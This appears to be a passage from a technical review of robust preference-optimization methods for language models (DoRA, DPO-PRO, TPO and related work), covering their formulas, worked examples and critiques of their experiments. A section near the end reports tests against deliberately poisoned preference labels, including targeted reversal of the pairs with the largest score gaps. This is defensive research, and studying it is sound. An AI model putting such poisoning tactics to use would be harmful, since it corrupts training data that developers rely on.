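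A more direct check is to ask people to judge some of the high-loss pairs again. Even careful raters change their minds, as the repeat judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed, so the developer also needs repeat judgements of some low-loss pairs for comparison. If raters reverse the high-loss labels far more often than the low-loss ones, most of the high-loss labels were probably errors and Dr. DPO is the better choice. KLDPO would be the better choice if the high-loss labels are stable and the raters resemble the people who supplied the original judgements.

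## DoRA: favouring human-like data in a mixed training set

DoRA (distribution-aware optimization for robust alignment) uses the text of each pair as well as its loss, whereas KLDPO and Wu and colleagues' Dr. DPO use only the loss. In *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment Under Distribution Shifts*, Zhu and colleagues train classifiers to recognise the kind of response that people preferred, then direct worst-case training towards examples that contain such responses. They designed DoRA for developers who supplement limited human data with responses from language models.

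### The mixture and its target

A training example in DoRA is a group, made up of one prompt and n responses ranked from best to worst. In the main experiments n is 4. Two responses come from the original dataset and two from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. Zhu and colleagues describe the responses to a prompt as a mixture:

p_train(y | x) = α × p_target(y | x) + β_1 × q_1(y | x) + β_2 × q_2(y | x) + …

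Here p_target is the distribution of human-preferred responses, each q is the distribution of another source, and the shares α, β_1, β_2 and so on add up to one. If one response in four is the preferred one, α is 0.25. The developer wants a policy that does well on the target, but the ordinary average loss is taken over the whole mixture.

This is a model of response shift. The prompts stay the same, and the equation has no term for how people judge a given set of responses.

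Human-preferred data can be written by models. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* that HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, compares model-generated responses. On that dataset, DoRA's classifiers learn to distinguish the model answers that annotators chose from the answers of other models.

### From classifier to calibration value

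DoRA computes one calibration value for each group, in four steps:

1. Train BERT classifiers to output 1 for human-preferred responses and 0 for responses from the other sources.
2. Turn each output c into odds, c / (1 − c). If the classifier is accurate and saw equal numbers of both kinds, an output of 0.8 gives odds of 4, which means that the target is four times as likely as the other source to produce that response.
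3. Add 1/n to the denominator, because the odds grow without limit as c approaches 1.
4. Average the results over the n responses in the group.

The full formula also corrects for the sizes and shares of the sources. Without those constants, the calibration value is

h = (1/n) × [ c_1 / (1 − c_1 + 1/n) + … + c_n / (1 − c_n + 1/n) ]

It lies between 0 and n. In an invented example with two groups of four responses, the classifier outputs are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 for group A, and 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 for group B. The calibration value is then 1.00 for group A and 0.35 for group B.

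These values differ from the usual importance weights because the odds compare the target with the other sources, while an importance weight compares it with the whole mixture, target included. For a classifier trained on the mixture in its true proportions, the importance weight of a response is c / α. With α at 0.25, a response with an output of 0.5 has an importance weight of 2, but it contributes only 0.67 to the sum above. DoRA's formula therefore gives doubtful responses less weight than exact reweighting would.

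Because the calibration value is an average over the group, DoRA would not favour any group over another in the main experiments if the classifiers were perfect. Every group there has one preferred response and three others. Perfect classifiers would output 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the rest, so the preferred response would contribute 4, the others would contribute nothing, and every group's calibration value would be 1. In this design, the values differ only where the classifiers are unsure or wrong. They would be more informative in a dataset where some groups had no human-preferred response.

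### How the value enters worst-case training

DoRA multiplies each group's loss l_i by its calibration value h_i, then looks for the worst reweighting of these products within a Kullback–Leibler ball, as KLDPO does for the plain losses. The same derivation gives

robust loss = λ × log [ average of exp( h_i × l_i / λ ) ]

where λ plays the part of KLDPO's temperature. Differentiating this shows that a group's influence on each update is proportional to

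h_i × exp( h_i × l_i / λ )

The calibration value appears both as an ordinary weight and inside the exponential. The table shows how much more influence group A has than group B when both have a loss of 2.

| Training | Influence of A relative to B |
|---|---|
| Worst-case training without calibration | 1 |
| Calibration values as plain weights | 2.8 |
| DoRA, λ = 4 | 3.9 |
| DoRA, λ = 1 | 10 |
| DoRA, λ = 0.5 | 38 |

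At λ = 1, the setting in the main experiments, group B's loss would have to rise to about 8.6 to have as much influence as group A. A group full of strange machine-written text therefore cannot easily dominate training just because the policy fits it badly, as it could with KLDPO. The weighting suppresses a group with an unusual but genuine human preference just as much if the classifiers rate it as unlike human data.

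Zhu and colleagues prove that gradient descent on this objective converges when each loss is convex. The losses of a large neural network are not convex, and even if training converged, the calibration values could still be wrong.

### Three base methods

DoRA can wrap around any loss, and the experiments use three that handle ranked groups:

- DPO in its ranking form. The model picks the best response from four, then the best of the remaining three, and so on, and the loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded order. An untuned policy has a loss of log 24, or about 3.2.
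- RRHF, which penalizes the policy whenever a lower-ranked response has a higher log-probability per token than a higher-ranked one, and adds an imitation term.
- LIRE, which turns the policy's probabilities for the responses into shares and maximizes the average reward under those shares.

LIRE fits the objective awkwardly because its loss is minus the average reward. When rewards are positive, the loss is negative, and the exponential then gives less weight to groups with higher calibration values at the same loss. If groups A and B both had a loss of −2, at λ = 1 group B would have about 1.3 times the influence of group A. Adding a constant to make all the losses positive would avoid this.

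The results below come from an earlier version of the paper, where the average calibration value sits outside the logarithm in the objective. As written, this objective multiplies the whole loss by a single number, so the balance between groups doesn't change. The code presumably applied the values group by group, but the formula doesn't show how.

The researchers trained Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B on 60,000 prompts from HH-RLHF and from a dataset of forum-post summaries, starting from models that had already learned to imitate the preferred responses. GPT-4o compared the tuned models' outputs with the datasets' preferred responses on 400 test prompts, with ties allowed. Each cell gives the win rate in percent, first without DoRA and then with it.

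| Base method | Mistral, dialogue | Pythia, dialogue | Mistral, summaries | Pythia, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.5, 58.5 | 39.5, 41.5 | 52.5, 55.0 | 41.0, 42.5 |
| RRHF | 40.0, 43.5 | 22.0, 24.5 | 61.0, 64.5 | 29.5, 33.5 |
| LIRE | 54.0, 57.5 | 28.0, 31.5 | 84.5, 84.0 | 35.0, 50.5 |

The win rate rose in eleven of the twelve comparisons, typically by about 3 points. With 400 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points, so only the 15.5-point gain for LIRE on Pythia summaries is convincing by itself. The consistency of the other gains is some evidence that DoRA helps, but the comparisons are not independent because they share test prompts and probably classifiers. For DPO on Mistral summaries, the loss rate also rose, from 27% to 30%, which cancels the gain.

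A separate test evaluated models trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of model responses rated by GPT-4, on AlpacaEval 2.0. DoRA raised win rates, corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers, from 5.9% to 6.6% for DPO, from 3.2% to 4.7% for RRHF and from 6.5% to 14.9% for LIRE. LIRE's answers also became 26% shorter.

Zhu and colleagues also trained the Mistral models further using only new dialogue responses that the models had generated. DoRA again improved on each base method. None of these responses came from the target distribution, so the calibration values could only reflect how closely each response resembled it.

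### Which ingredient does the work

DoRA combines calibration values with worst-case training, and the ablations test each without the other. The table shows Mistral's win rates on dialogue.

| Base method | Neither | Calibration only | Worst case only | DoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.5 | 55.0 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| RRHF | 40.0 | 43.0 | 38.0 | 43.5 |
| LIRE | 54.0 | 53.0 | 57.5 | 57.5 |

The whole gain comes from worst-case training for DPO and LIRE, and from the classifiers for RRHF. On summaries, worst-case training alone lowered LIRE's score by 6 points, and adding the calibration values recovered nearly all of that loss. DPO again did equally well without the calibration values.

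Calibration mattered more on AlpacaEval, where using the values as plain weights raised LIRE from 6.5% to 11.5%, more than half of DoRA's gain. The values therefore seem to contain some useful information, but how much depends heavily on the base method and the dataset, and most of the differences on dialogue are within the margin of error. These results give developers who use DPO little reason to train the classifiers.

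The researchers also varied λ, using Pythia on summaries. The win rate rose slightly and unevenly as λ increased from 0.5 to 4, and they interpret this as a sign that stronger robustness helps. But in their formula, a larger λ puts less emphasis on the worst case, bringing DoRA closer to a plain average weighted by the calibration values. If the increase in win rate is more than noise, it therefore suggests that milder worst-case training works better.

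DoRA was also compared with RSO (statistical rejection sampling optimization), which generates extra responses and keeps those that a good policy would be likely to produce. On dialogue, DoRA had a higher win rate than RSO when used with DPO (58.5% against 54.0%) and LIRE (57.5% against 56.0%), but a lower one with RRHF (43.5% against 46.5%). To save computation, RSO was given 8 candidate responses per prompt instead of the 64 in its original paper, which probably put it at a disadvantage.

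### When the classifiers learn style

Telling sources apart is easy and requires little understanding of what makes an answer good. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which of five chat models had written a response. A fine-tuned BERT, the kind of classifier DoRA uses, was right 91% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Shuffling the words in each response barely reduced a stronger classifier's accuracy, so most of the signal came from each model's word choice. Asking the models for short answers or plain text did not remove the signal.

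A DoRA classifier could therefore reach high accuracy by recognising favourite phrases. Whether that hurts depends on how closely style correlates with preference, and Yuan and colleagues have evidence that the link is weak. They fine-tuned a model on human-written answers and scored each response by how much more likely it was under the tuned model than under the original. On held-out prompts, the human answer scored higher than the model's in essentially every case. The same scores barely predicted which response people preferred in HH-RLHF and two other preference datasets. Among responses of similar length, their accuracy was at or below chance.

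DoRA's classifiers have an advantage over these scores, because their positive examples are responses that people chose, not just wrote. But their negative examples differ from the positive ones in source as well as quality, and nothing in the training makes a classifier ignore the source. A stricter test would check whether the classifier still gives the chosen response a higher output than the rejected one when both come from the same model and are matched in length.

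The paper's sample answers show how a model can move closer to its target and give worse advice. For a question about how to make pizza dough, the dataset's preferred response is three short sentences about flour, salt and water, with no yeast. The model tuned with LIRE alone includes yeast. With DoRA added, the model's answer is closer to the dataset's, but it leaves out the yeast while still telling the user to let the dough rise. This is a single sample, so it doesn't show how DoRA affects answers on average.

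Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the separate problem of poor calibration: a classifier may pick out the right responses and still be overconfident. The 1/n term limits the effect of this overconfidence. With four responses, raising the classifier's output from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the raw odds by about five, but raises the response's contribution only from 3.2 to 3.8.

### When people's judgements have changed

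DoRA needs a list of sources, a choice of which one is the target, and enough target examples to train the classifiers, but the developer doesn't have to say what is wrong with each example. The researchers note that they assume each response comes from a specific known distribution, which may not be true of data gathered from many places. The classifiers also cannot detect a prompt shift, because every prompt in the main experiments comes with both preferred and synthetic responses, so the source labels don't indicate which prompts users will send later.

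IW-DPO needs a new sample from deployment, while DoRA takes its target distribution from data the developer already has. This saves annotation work, but it assumes that future users will like what the original annotators liked.

Suppose the annotators preferred brief answers and the new users prefer thorough ones. The old classifiers would give high calibration values to groups with brief answers, and DoRA would move the policy further from what users want than an unweighted method might. If the developer retrained the classifiers on responses that the new users chose, groups with thorough answers would get more weight, but the ranking inside each group would still put the brief answers first. A calibration value is a positive number for the whole group, so it can change the size of an update but not its direction. DoRA would therefore push hardest against thorough answers in the groups that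 contain the best examples of them.

In these experiments, reward models produced the rankings. They agreed with the recorded human choices on 74.6% of pairs for HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback and 89.2% for summaries. To correct the rankings, the developer would also have to retrain the reward model on the new users' choices, which requires the same kind of labelled pairs from deployment that IW-DPO needs.

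## TPO and DPO-PRO: protecting each part of the data, or the labels alone

KLDPO and WDPO protect whole preference pairs against any nearby change, which can make training too cautious. Two later methods limit what can change in the worst case. DPO-PRO (DPO with preference robustness), from October 2025, protects only the preference labels. TPO, from October 2026, protects the mix of user groups, the prompts and the labels, with a separate radius for each.

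### The case for protecting only the labels

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* introduces DPO-PRO. The researchers conclude that robust training should vary only the label probabilities and leave the prompts and responses unchanged. Developers draw prompts from a pool they control and usually sample responses from the reference policy, so uncertainty about both should shrink as they collect more data. Developers who tune in several rounds also keep replacing old prompts and responses with new ones. The preference labels stay uncertain however many developers collect, because people are subjective and inconsistent, and models that label in their place make errors.

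This argument fits noise better than shift. A tutoring service that collects more term-time questions learns more precisely what pupils ask in term time, but still doesn't know what they will ask in August. And if new users have stable tastes of their own, fresh labels can correct for them, just as fresh prompts can correct for a new topic. The ChatGPT and Claude usage figures discussed earlier also suggest that prompts change too much for a developer to treat them as fixed.

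DPO-PRO begins with a soft label q, the estimated share of judges who prefer y1. Training replaces q with the share p that gives the highest loss, subject to

(p − q)² / [ q(1 − q) ] ≤ ρ

The loss with y1 preferred minus the loss with y2 preferred is −m, where m is the DPO margin. The worst p therefore always moves against the policy. If the policy favours y1, p falls to q − √(ρ q(1 − q)), and if it favours y2, p rises by the same amount, within the limits of 0 and 1. The result is the ordinary loss plus a penalty:

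robust loss = DPO loss + |p − q| × |m|

The formula gives p directly, so the method adds almost no computation and needs none of the approximations in WDPO and KLDPO. The penalty is largest when judges are nearly evenly split and disappears when they are unanimous. The table shows the best margin for the short answer at the three radii in the paper's experiments.

| Users who prefer the short answer | DPO | Radius 0.008 | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.1 |
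|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.93 | 1.72 | 1.42 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0 |

These radii are better suited to errors in estimating q than to real changes in taste. At a radius of 0.1, a share of 90% can fall only to about 81%. The radius would have to be 1 to cover the fall from 90% to 60% in the "both changed" case.

Most preference datasets record a single choice per pair, so q is 0 or 1. The ball then contains only that value, and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. A developer can get soft labels by collecting several votes, asking a model judge repeatedly, or converting a reward model's scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. Replacing 1 with 1 − ε also works, but every pair then gets the same penalty coefficient.

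Soft labels from a model inherit its biases. In the earlier example, 60% of users preferred the short answer, but the labelling model picked it 30% of the time. A radius of 0.1 lets p rise only to 44%, so the best margin is −0.22. That is less harmful than ordinary DPO's −0.85, but it still favours the wrong answer.

### How DPO-PRO performed

The researchers tuned Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback. A reward model supplied the true preference shares, and the researchers then mixed each share with its opposite:

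noisy share = (1 − α) × true share + α × (1 − true share)

The table gives win rates, in percent, against the dataset's chosen responses. The first figure in each cell comes from a reward model and the second from GPT-4o-mini as judge.

| Method | α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8, 43.8 | 28.2, 36.2 | 21.8, 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4, 44.9 | 29.1, 38.8 | 21.4, 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.008 | 32.6, 43.2 | 27.8, 35.2 | 22.0, 28.8 |
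| DPO-PRO, radius 0.1 | 27.2, 40.3 | 27.0, 33.5 | 24.1, 28.0 |

On the reward model's scores, DPO-PRO trails both baselines at α = 0.3 at every radius tested, although the researchers write that it beats both at every noise level. GPT-4o-mini ranked it below both baselines except at α = 0.6.

In that last setting, α is above one half, which reverses the majority on every pair. Even a unanimous preference becomes a 40% share, so a model trained on these labels learns the wrong preferences. At a radius of 0.1, the worst-case share then always crosses 50%, and the best margin is zero on every pair. DPO-PRO probably leads there because it hardly tunes the model. That is sensible when labels are reversed, but it is weak evidence that the method learns well from noisy labels.

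The Dr. DPO baseline may also be mislabeled. The appendix gives its loss as β′ log [ average of exp( l_i / β′ ) ], which omits both minus signs in Wu and colleagues' formula. Without them, the loss has the KLDPO form, which gives high-loss pairs more weight instead of less. If the code follows the appendix, the baseline is not Dr. DPO.

A second experiment used data from ARMMAN, a non-profit that phones expectant and new mothers in India with health advice. Given an instruction such as "Focus on those with high education", the model had to write a scoring rule for deciding who should receive one of a limited number of live calls. The soft labels came from a model judge that compared each of 9,500 pairs of rules ten times. Without added noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With noise at α = 0.3, DPO fell to 45.0% and DPO-PRO rose to 63.9%. Noise shouldn't improve a method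 by 29 points, so these figures may vary a lot between runs.

The sample rules give some idea of this caution. When asked to prefer young and elderly mothers, the model tuned with DPO on noisy labels rewarded age but also low education and low income, which the instruction didn't mention. The DPO-PRO model dropped the income term but kept the education one.

### Protecting only prompts, or only against label errors

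Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, make the opposite choice and aim to protect against new prompts. Their robust DPO looks for the worst weights q_i on each batch of n pairs, subject to

½ × [ |q_1 − 1/n| + … + |q_n − 1/n| ] ≤ ρ

The left side is the total variation distance, the amount of weight that has to move. With ten pairs and a radius of 0.2, the two pairs with the lowest losses lose all their weight, and the pair with the highest loss ends up with 30% of the total. At a radius of 1, the pair with the highest loss in each batch gets all the weight.

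We can interpret this as protection against prompt shift only if we assume that the recorded judgements stay correct and that future prompts resemble some of the old ones. The formula enforces neither assumption. It weights whole pairs, so, like KLDPO, it cannot distinguish a difficult prompt from a wrong label.

The researchers trained Gemma-2B on 400,000 pairs from a collection called Unified-Feedback. At a radius of 0.8, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 70.6% on HHH Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and from 61.1% to 63.5% on MT Bench, a set of conversation tasks. It also rose from 60.9% to 64.4% on Unified-Feedback, where the data had not shifted. The larger gain on familiar data suggests that concentrating on hard pairs improved training in general. Reward models, however, did much worse at a large radius. Their average score on another benchmark, RewardBench, was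 72.3% with ordinary training, 72.9% at a radius of 0.2 and 46.4% at a radius of 1.

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, address errors in the labels. If a weight g⁺ applies to labels for y1 and g⁻ to labels for y2, and the noisy share for y1 is q, the best DPO margin is

m = log( q / (1 − q) ) + log( g⁺ / g⁻ )

The right ratio of weights therefore cancels the noise. Suppose 90% of users prefer the short answer, but 20% of labels flip at random. Then only 74% of labels favor the short answer, and the best margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05. Giving those labels 3.2 times the weight of the others restores the margin to 2.20.

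Finding this ratio normally requires some clean labels, which the paper calls metadata. Qu and colleagues train a small network to set the weights without clean labels. They translate each prompt into Chinese and back, leave both responses unchanged, and adjust the weights so that the tuned policy's preferences stay the same after the rewording. They report better results than several DPO baselines on summarization and dialogue with randomly flipped labels.

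The proof that ideal weights recover the clean solution assumes that the true preference for a given pair is the same everywhere, so it does not cover changes in taste. It also relies on clean labels. The rewording test does not need them, but assumes instead that consistency indicates correctness. Random errors tend to make a policy inconsistent, but if annotators always chose longer answers, a policy could learn that habit and still pass the test perfectly.

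### Three radii in one objective

Jian and Yang do not choose one part to protect. TPO divides the training data into groups, where group g has a share α_g of the data, and lets the worst case change three things:

- The weight ω_g of each group can differ from α_g, as long as the total variation distance stays within a group radius.
- The prompts in each group can move within a prompt radius, which limits the squared distance between old and new embeddings.
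- Each recorded label can flip with a probability of at most r, the label radius.

Training then solves

minimize over policies [ maximum over ω of Σ ω_g × worst loss in group g ]

where the worst loss in each group already includes the changes to prompts and labels. The three choices are independent, so the worst case can first flip labels on each pair, then move the prompts, and finally reweight the groups. This independence makes the problem tractable. It also means that training prepares for combinations that may never occur, such as one group's share growing sharply just as all its preferences weaken.

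Group Robust Preference Optimization, a 2024 method by Ramesh and colleagues, uses the group part on its own. Its groups are sections of the users or the data, such as one country's annotators, and training gives more weight to the group with the highest loss. The method is usually abbreviated to GRPO, as is Group Relative Policy Optimization, a largely unrelated reinforcement learning method in Karouzos and colleagues' comparison, where a group is a set of answers to one prompt.

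### The label penalty and its best margin

With the chosen response listed first, the loss on a pair is −log σ(m). If the label flips with probability e, the expected loss is

(1 − e) × [ −log σ(m) ] + e × [ −log σ(−m) ] = −log σ(m) + e × m

because −log σ(−m) is always larger than −log σ(m) by exactly m. When m is positive, the worst case flips as often as it can, so e = r. When m is negative, flipping would lower the loss, so e = 0. Hence

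worst-case loss = −log σ(m) + r × max(m, 0)

For a positive margin, the slope of this loss is r − σ(−m), which is zero at

m = log( (1 − r) / r )

With TPO, the best margin is about 4.6 for a label radius of 0.01, 2.9 for 0.05, 1.4 for 0.2, and zero for 0.5 or more. Ordinary DPO does not limit the margin for a pair with a single label. The penalties in TPO and DPO-PRO are both multiples of the margin, but DPO-PRO's disappears when a pair has only one label. TPO's penalty still applies, so TPO suits most developers' datasets, which have one label per pair.

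When users disagree about a pair and a share p > 1/2 of them prefers the short answer, the best margin m satisfies σ(m) = p(1 − r), unless p(1 − r) is below one half, in which case the best margin is zero. Raising the label radius r from 0 to 0.05 lowers the best margin from 2.20 to 1.77 when 90% of users prefer the short answer, and from 0.41 to 0.28 when 60% do.

### The training loop

Solving the full problem exactly at every step would take too long, so TPO alternates between three stages for each batch:

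1. Change the embeddings of each prompt in the direction that raises the loss, and shrink the change if it exceeds the prompt radius. The responses stay as they are.
2. Calculate each group's loss on the altered prompts and multiply its weight by exp(step size × loss). If the rescaled weights lie outside the group radius, replace them with the closest weights inside it.
3. Update the policy to reduce the weighted loss, treating the altered prompts and the group weights as constants.

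The label penalty is part of the loss throughout training, while the group weights change gradually. Suppose two groups have shares of 80% and 20% and losses of 0.4 and 0.9. With a step size of 0.1, one update changes their weights to 79.2% and 20.8%. If the second group's loss stays higher, its weight keeps rising until it reaches the limit, which is 30% for a group radius of 0.1.

On two H100 processors, group weighting added 3.5 minutes to the DPO training time of a one-billion-parameter model. The prompt changes added about 10 more minutes, and the label penalty added about 1.

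In the experiments, the first stage takes only one gradient step, with a step size of 0.001. At the largest prompt radius in the search, 0.01, the change to a prompt can be up to 0.14 long. A single step can reach this limit only if the gradient is longer than about 140, so the radius may have no effect for most prompts. This would explain why Jian and Yang found that performance stopped improving soon after they raised the radius from very small values.

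For log-linear policies, they prove the same n^(−1/4) convergence rate, up to logarithmic factors, that Xu and colleagues proved for WDPO. Here, however, n is the number of pairs in the smallest group. If that group holds 3% of 10,000 pairs, n is 300.

### The combined-shift test

The main benchmark uses short English social media posts labelled by emotion. The policy continues the first four tokens of a post, and a reward model scores eight continuations for anger and fear. The highest- and lowest-scoring continuations form a pair. Jian and Yang then shift the data in three ways, separately and together:

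- Groups: an automatic method sorts the pairs into six clusters. In training these hold 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% of the data, and in the test they are equal.
- Prompts: a synonym replaces at most one word per prompt, chosen from six words such as "happy" and "afraid".
- Preferences: the weight on anger rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the weight on fear falls to match.

The table shows preference accuracy (in percent) under the combined shift for two small models, averaged over three runs. In each single-part row, protection for the other two parts is switched off.

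| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B, average | Qwen2.5-0.5B, worst group | LLaMA-3.2-1B, average | LLaMA-3.2-1B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 82.60 | 76.40 | 87.44 | 82.61 |
| Dr. DPO | 81.27 | 75.22 | 85.51 | 79.13 |
| WDPO | 84.21 | 78.76 | 86.71 | 81.16 |
| Groups only | 82.06 | 76.11 | 87.54 | 82.90 |
| Prompts only | 84.37 | 79.65 | 87.63 | 82.03 |
| Labels only | 83.24 | 76.11 | 87.87 | 82.61 |
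| TPO | 85.25 | 79.94 | 88.31 | 83.19 |

TPO scores highest in every column. On Qwen, its average is 2.65 points above DPO's, well beyond the standard deviation between runs of about 0.8 to 0.9 points. Its 0.88-point lead over prompt protection alone is much less certain. WDPO, which uses a single ball around the whole distribution, achieves most of TPO's gain over DPO on Qwen but does worse than DPO on LLaMA.

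The worst-group results rest on few examples. The reported percentages are consistent with a worst group of about 113 test pairs for Qwen and 115 for LLaMA. If so, TPO's lead over prompt protection on Qwen would be a total of one pair across three runs, and its lead over DPO on LLaMA would be a total of two. Its 3.5-point lead over DPO on Qwen would be about four pairs per run.

The single-part results also cast doubt on the idea that each component handles its own kind of shift. When only preferences changed, protecting prompts scored 85.02% on Qwen, compared with 83.28% for protecting labels. When only the group shares changed, protecting prompts gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.43%, compared with 76.76% for protecting groups. Small changes to the embeddings may simply regularize this model well.

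A comparison with unshifted data gives mixed results. The table shows how many points TPO gained over DPO in average accuracy, including two larger models from the appendix.

| Model | No shift | Combined shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.08 | 2.65 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.09 | 3.16 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.82 | 0.87 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 5.31 | 5.23 |

The Qwen models gain more when the data shift, as expected from a robust method. The LLaMA models gain at least as much without a shift, so most of their improvement probably comes from better training in general.

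The way the researchers tuned TPO may contribute to this. They chose the radii and other settings by average accuracy on a validation set with no shift. That is fair, because a developer would not have shifted data either, but it favours settings that help on familiar data. The search grid has up to 640 combinations, though the researchers may not have tried them all. DPO has none of these settings, and the researchers kept its β and learning rate fixed.

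TPO's group guarantee also did not cover the group shift that the researchers built for the test. That shift makes the six clusters equal, which moves 32% of the weight between them, but the largest group radius in the search grid is 0.2.

These shifts have mild effects. DPO loses 4.3 points under the combined shift on the smaller Qwen model and 1.3 on the smaller LLaMA model. Moving most of the weight from fear to anger seems to have changed few of the preferences the models had learned, perhaps because the best and worst of eight continuations differ on both emotions. If the researchers selected the test pairs with the new weights, the pairs would also have changed, adding a response shift that TPO does not model.

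### Poisoned labels and general benchmarks

Jian and Yang also tested TPO against deliberate tampering with the training labels. They reversed 10% to 40% of the labels, left the test set clean, and trained the smaller LLaMA model with only TPO's label part switched on.

When labels were reversed at random, rDPO, which corrects the loss for an assumed rate of random flips, performed best. TPO generally beat DPO and was close to Dr. DPO. Another test reversed the labels on the pairs whose reward-model scores differed most, as a clever attacker might. Dr. DPO did well at low reversal rates, but TPO beat every other method at higher ones.

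TPO still learns from reversed labels. If the policy's ranking contradicts a label by a margin of 3, the penalty is zero and the pair's gradient is scaled by 0.95, as in DPO. Dr. DPO would sharply reduce that pair's influence. TPO's penalty matters only once the policy's ranking matches the label, when it keeps the margin from growing. This may help when so many labels are wrong that the policy can't be used to identify them, which is where TPO did best.

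On the OpenLLM Leaderboard, TPO mainly improved instruction following. An 8B LLaMA model's instruction-following score rose from 75.4% to 79.6% at a label radius of 0.005, but only to 77.5% at 0.01. The 3B model did best at 0.05. The differences between methods were small with the 1B model, which averaged 28.30% over all six benchmarks with DPO, 28.77% with TPO and 28.95% with Dr. DPO.

DPO's score of 75.4% matches KLDPO's score with a LLaMA model of this size in Xu and colleagues' tests, where DPO did much worse. Those tests used different preference data and a β of 0.01 instead of 0.1. Part of KLDPO's large gain there may have come from the lower β letting the DPO baseline move too far from the reference policy.

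### Choosing three radii for an unknown shift

TPO's objective does not require the developer to name the shift type, but setting the radii comes close to doing so. Setting the label radius to zero means assuming that preferences will not change, and setting the group radius to zero means assuming that the mix of groups will not change. If the two types of prompt in the short-and-long example are treated as the groups, the example shows what each explanation would require.

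| | Mix changed | Preference changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group radius needed | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Label radius needed, type A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Label radius needed, type B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To cover all three changes, a developer needs a group radius of 0.6 and a label radius of 0.5 for type A. At that label radius, the best margin for type A is zero. TPO allows a different label radius for each group, so the policy could still learn type B's preference for long answers. A single KL ball large enough to cover these changes would erase that preference too.

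The next table shows the average loss in each case if the policy can set the two margins freely.

| Policy | No shift | Mix changed | Preference changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.38 | 0.55 | 1.17 | 0.76 |
| Label radius 0.33, type A only | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Label radius 0.33, both types | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Untuned | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When both parts of the data change, protecting type A alone gives the lowest possible loss. Protecting both types equally is barely better than not tuning, though it is the natural choice for a developer who does not know whose preferences will change. The group weights have no effect here because the margin for each type can be set independently. They would matter more in a real policy, where types of prompt share parameters.

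When Jian and Yang varied one radius at a time on the 1B model, the group radius made little difference. The label radius mattered most, and performance fell when it was too large.

The developer also has to supply the groups. The researchers used clusters in one experiment and UltraFeedback's categories in another, but these groups may not reflect how users differ. A service that opens in a new country gets no help from the group part unless an existing group resembles its new users.

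TPO keeps each prompt's response pairs fixed within a group, on the grounds that an offline dataset cannot change. If a later version of the assistant writes longer answers, reweighting the groups can partly cover this shift, provided that some groups contain more long answers than others. The clusters might differ in this way, since the researchers formed them from both prompts and responses. Otherwise, TPO does not protect against a response shift, whichever radii the developer picks.
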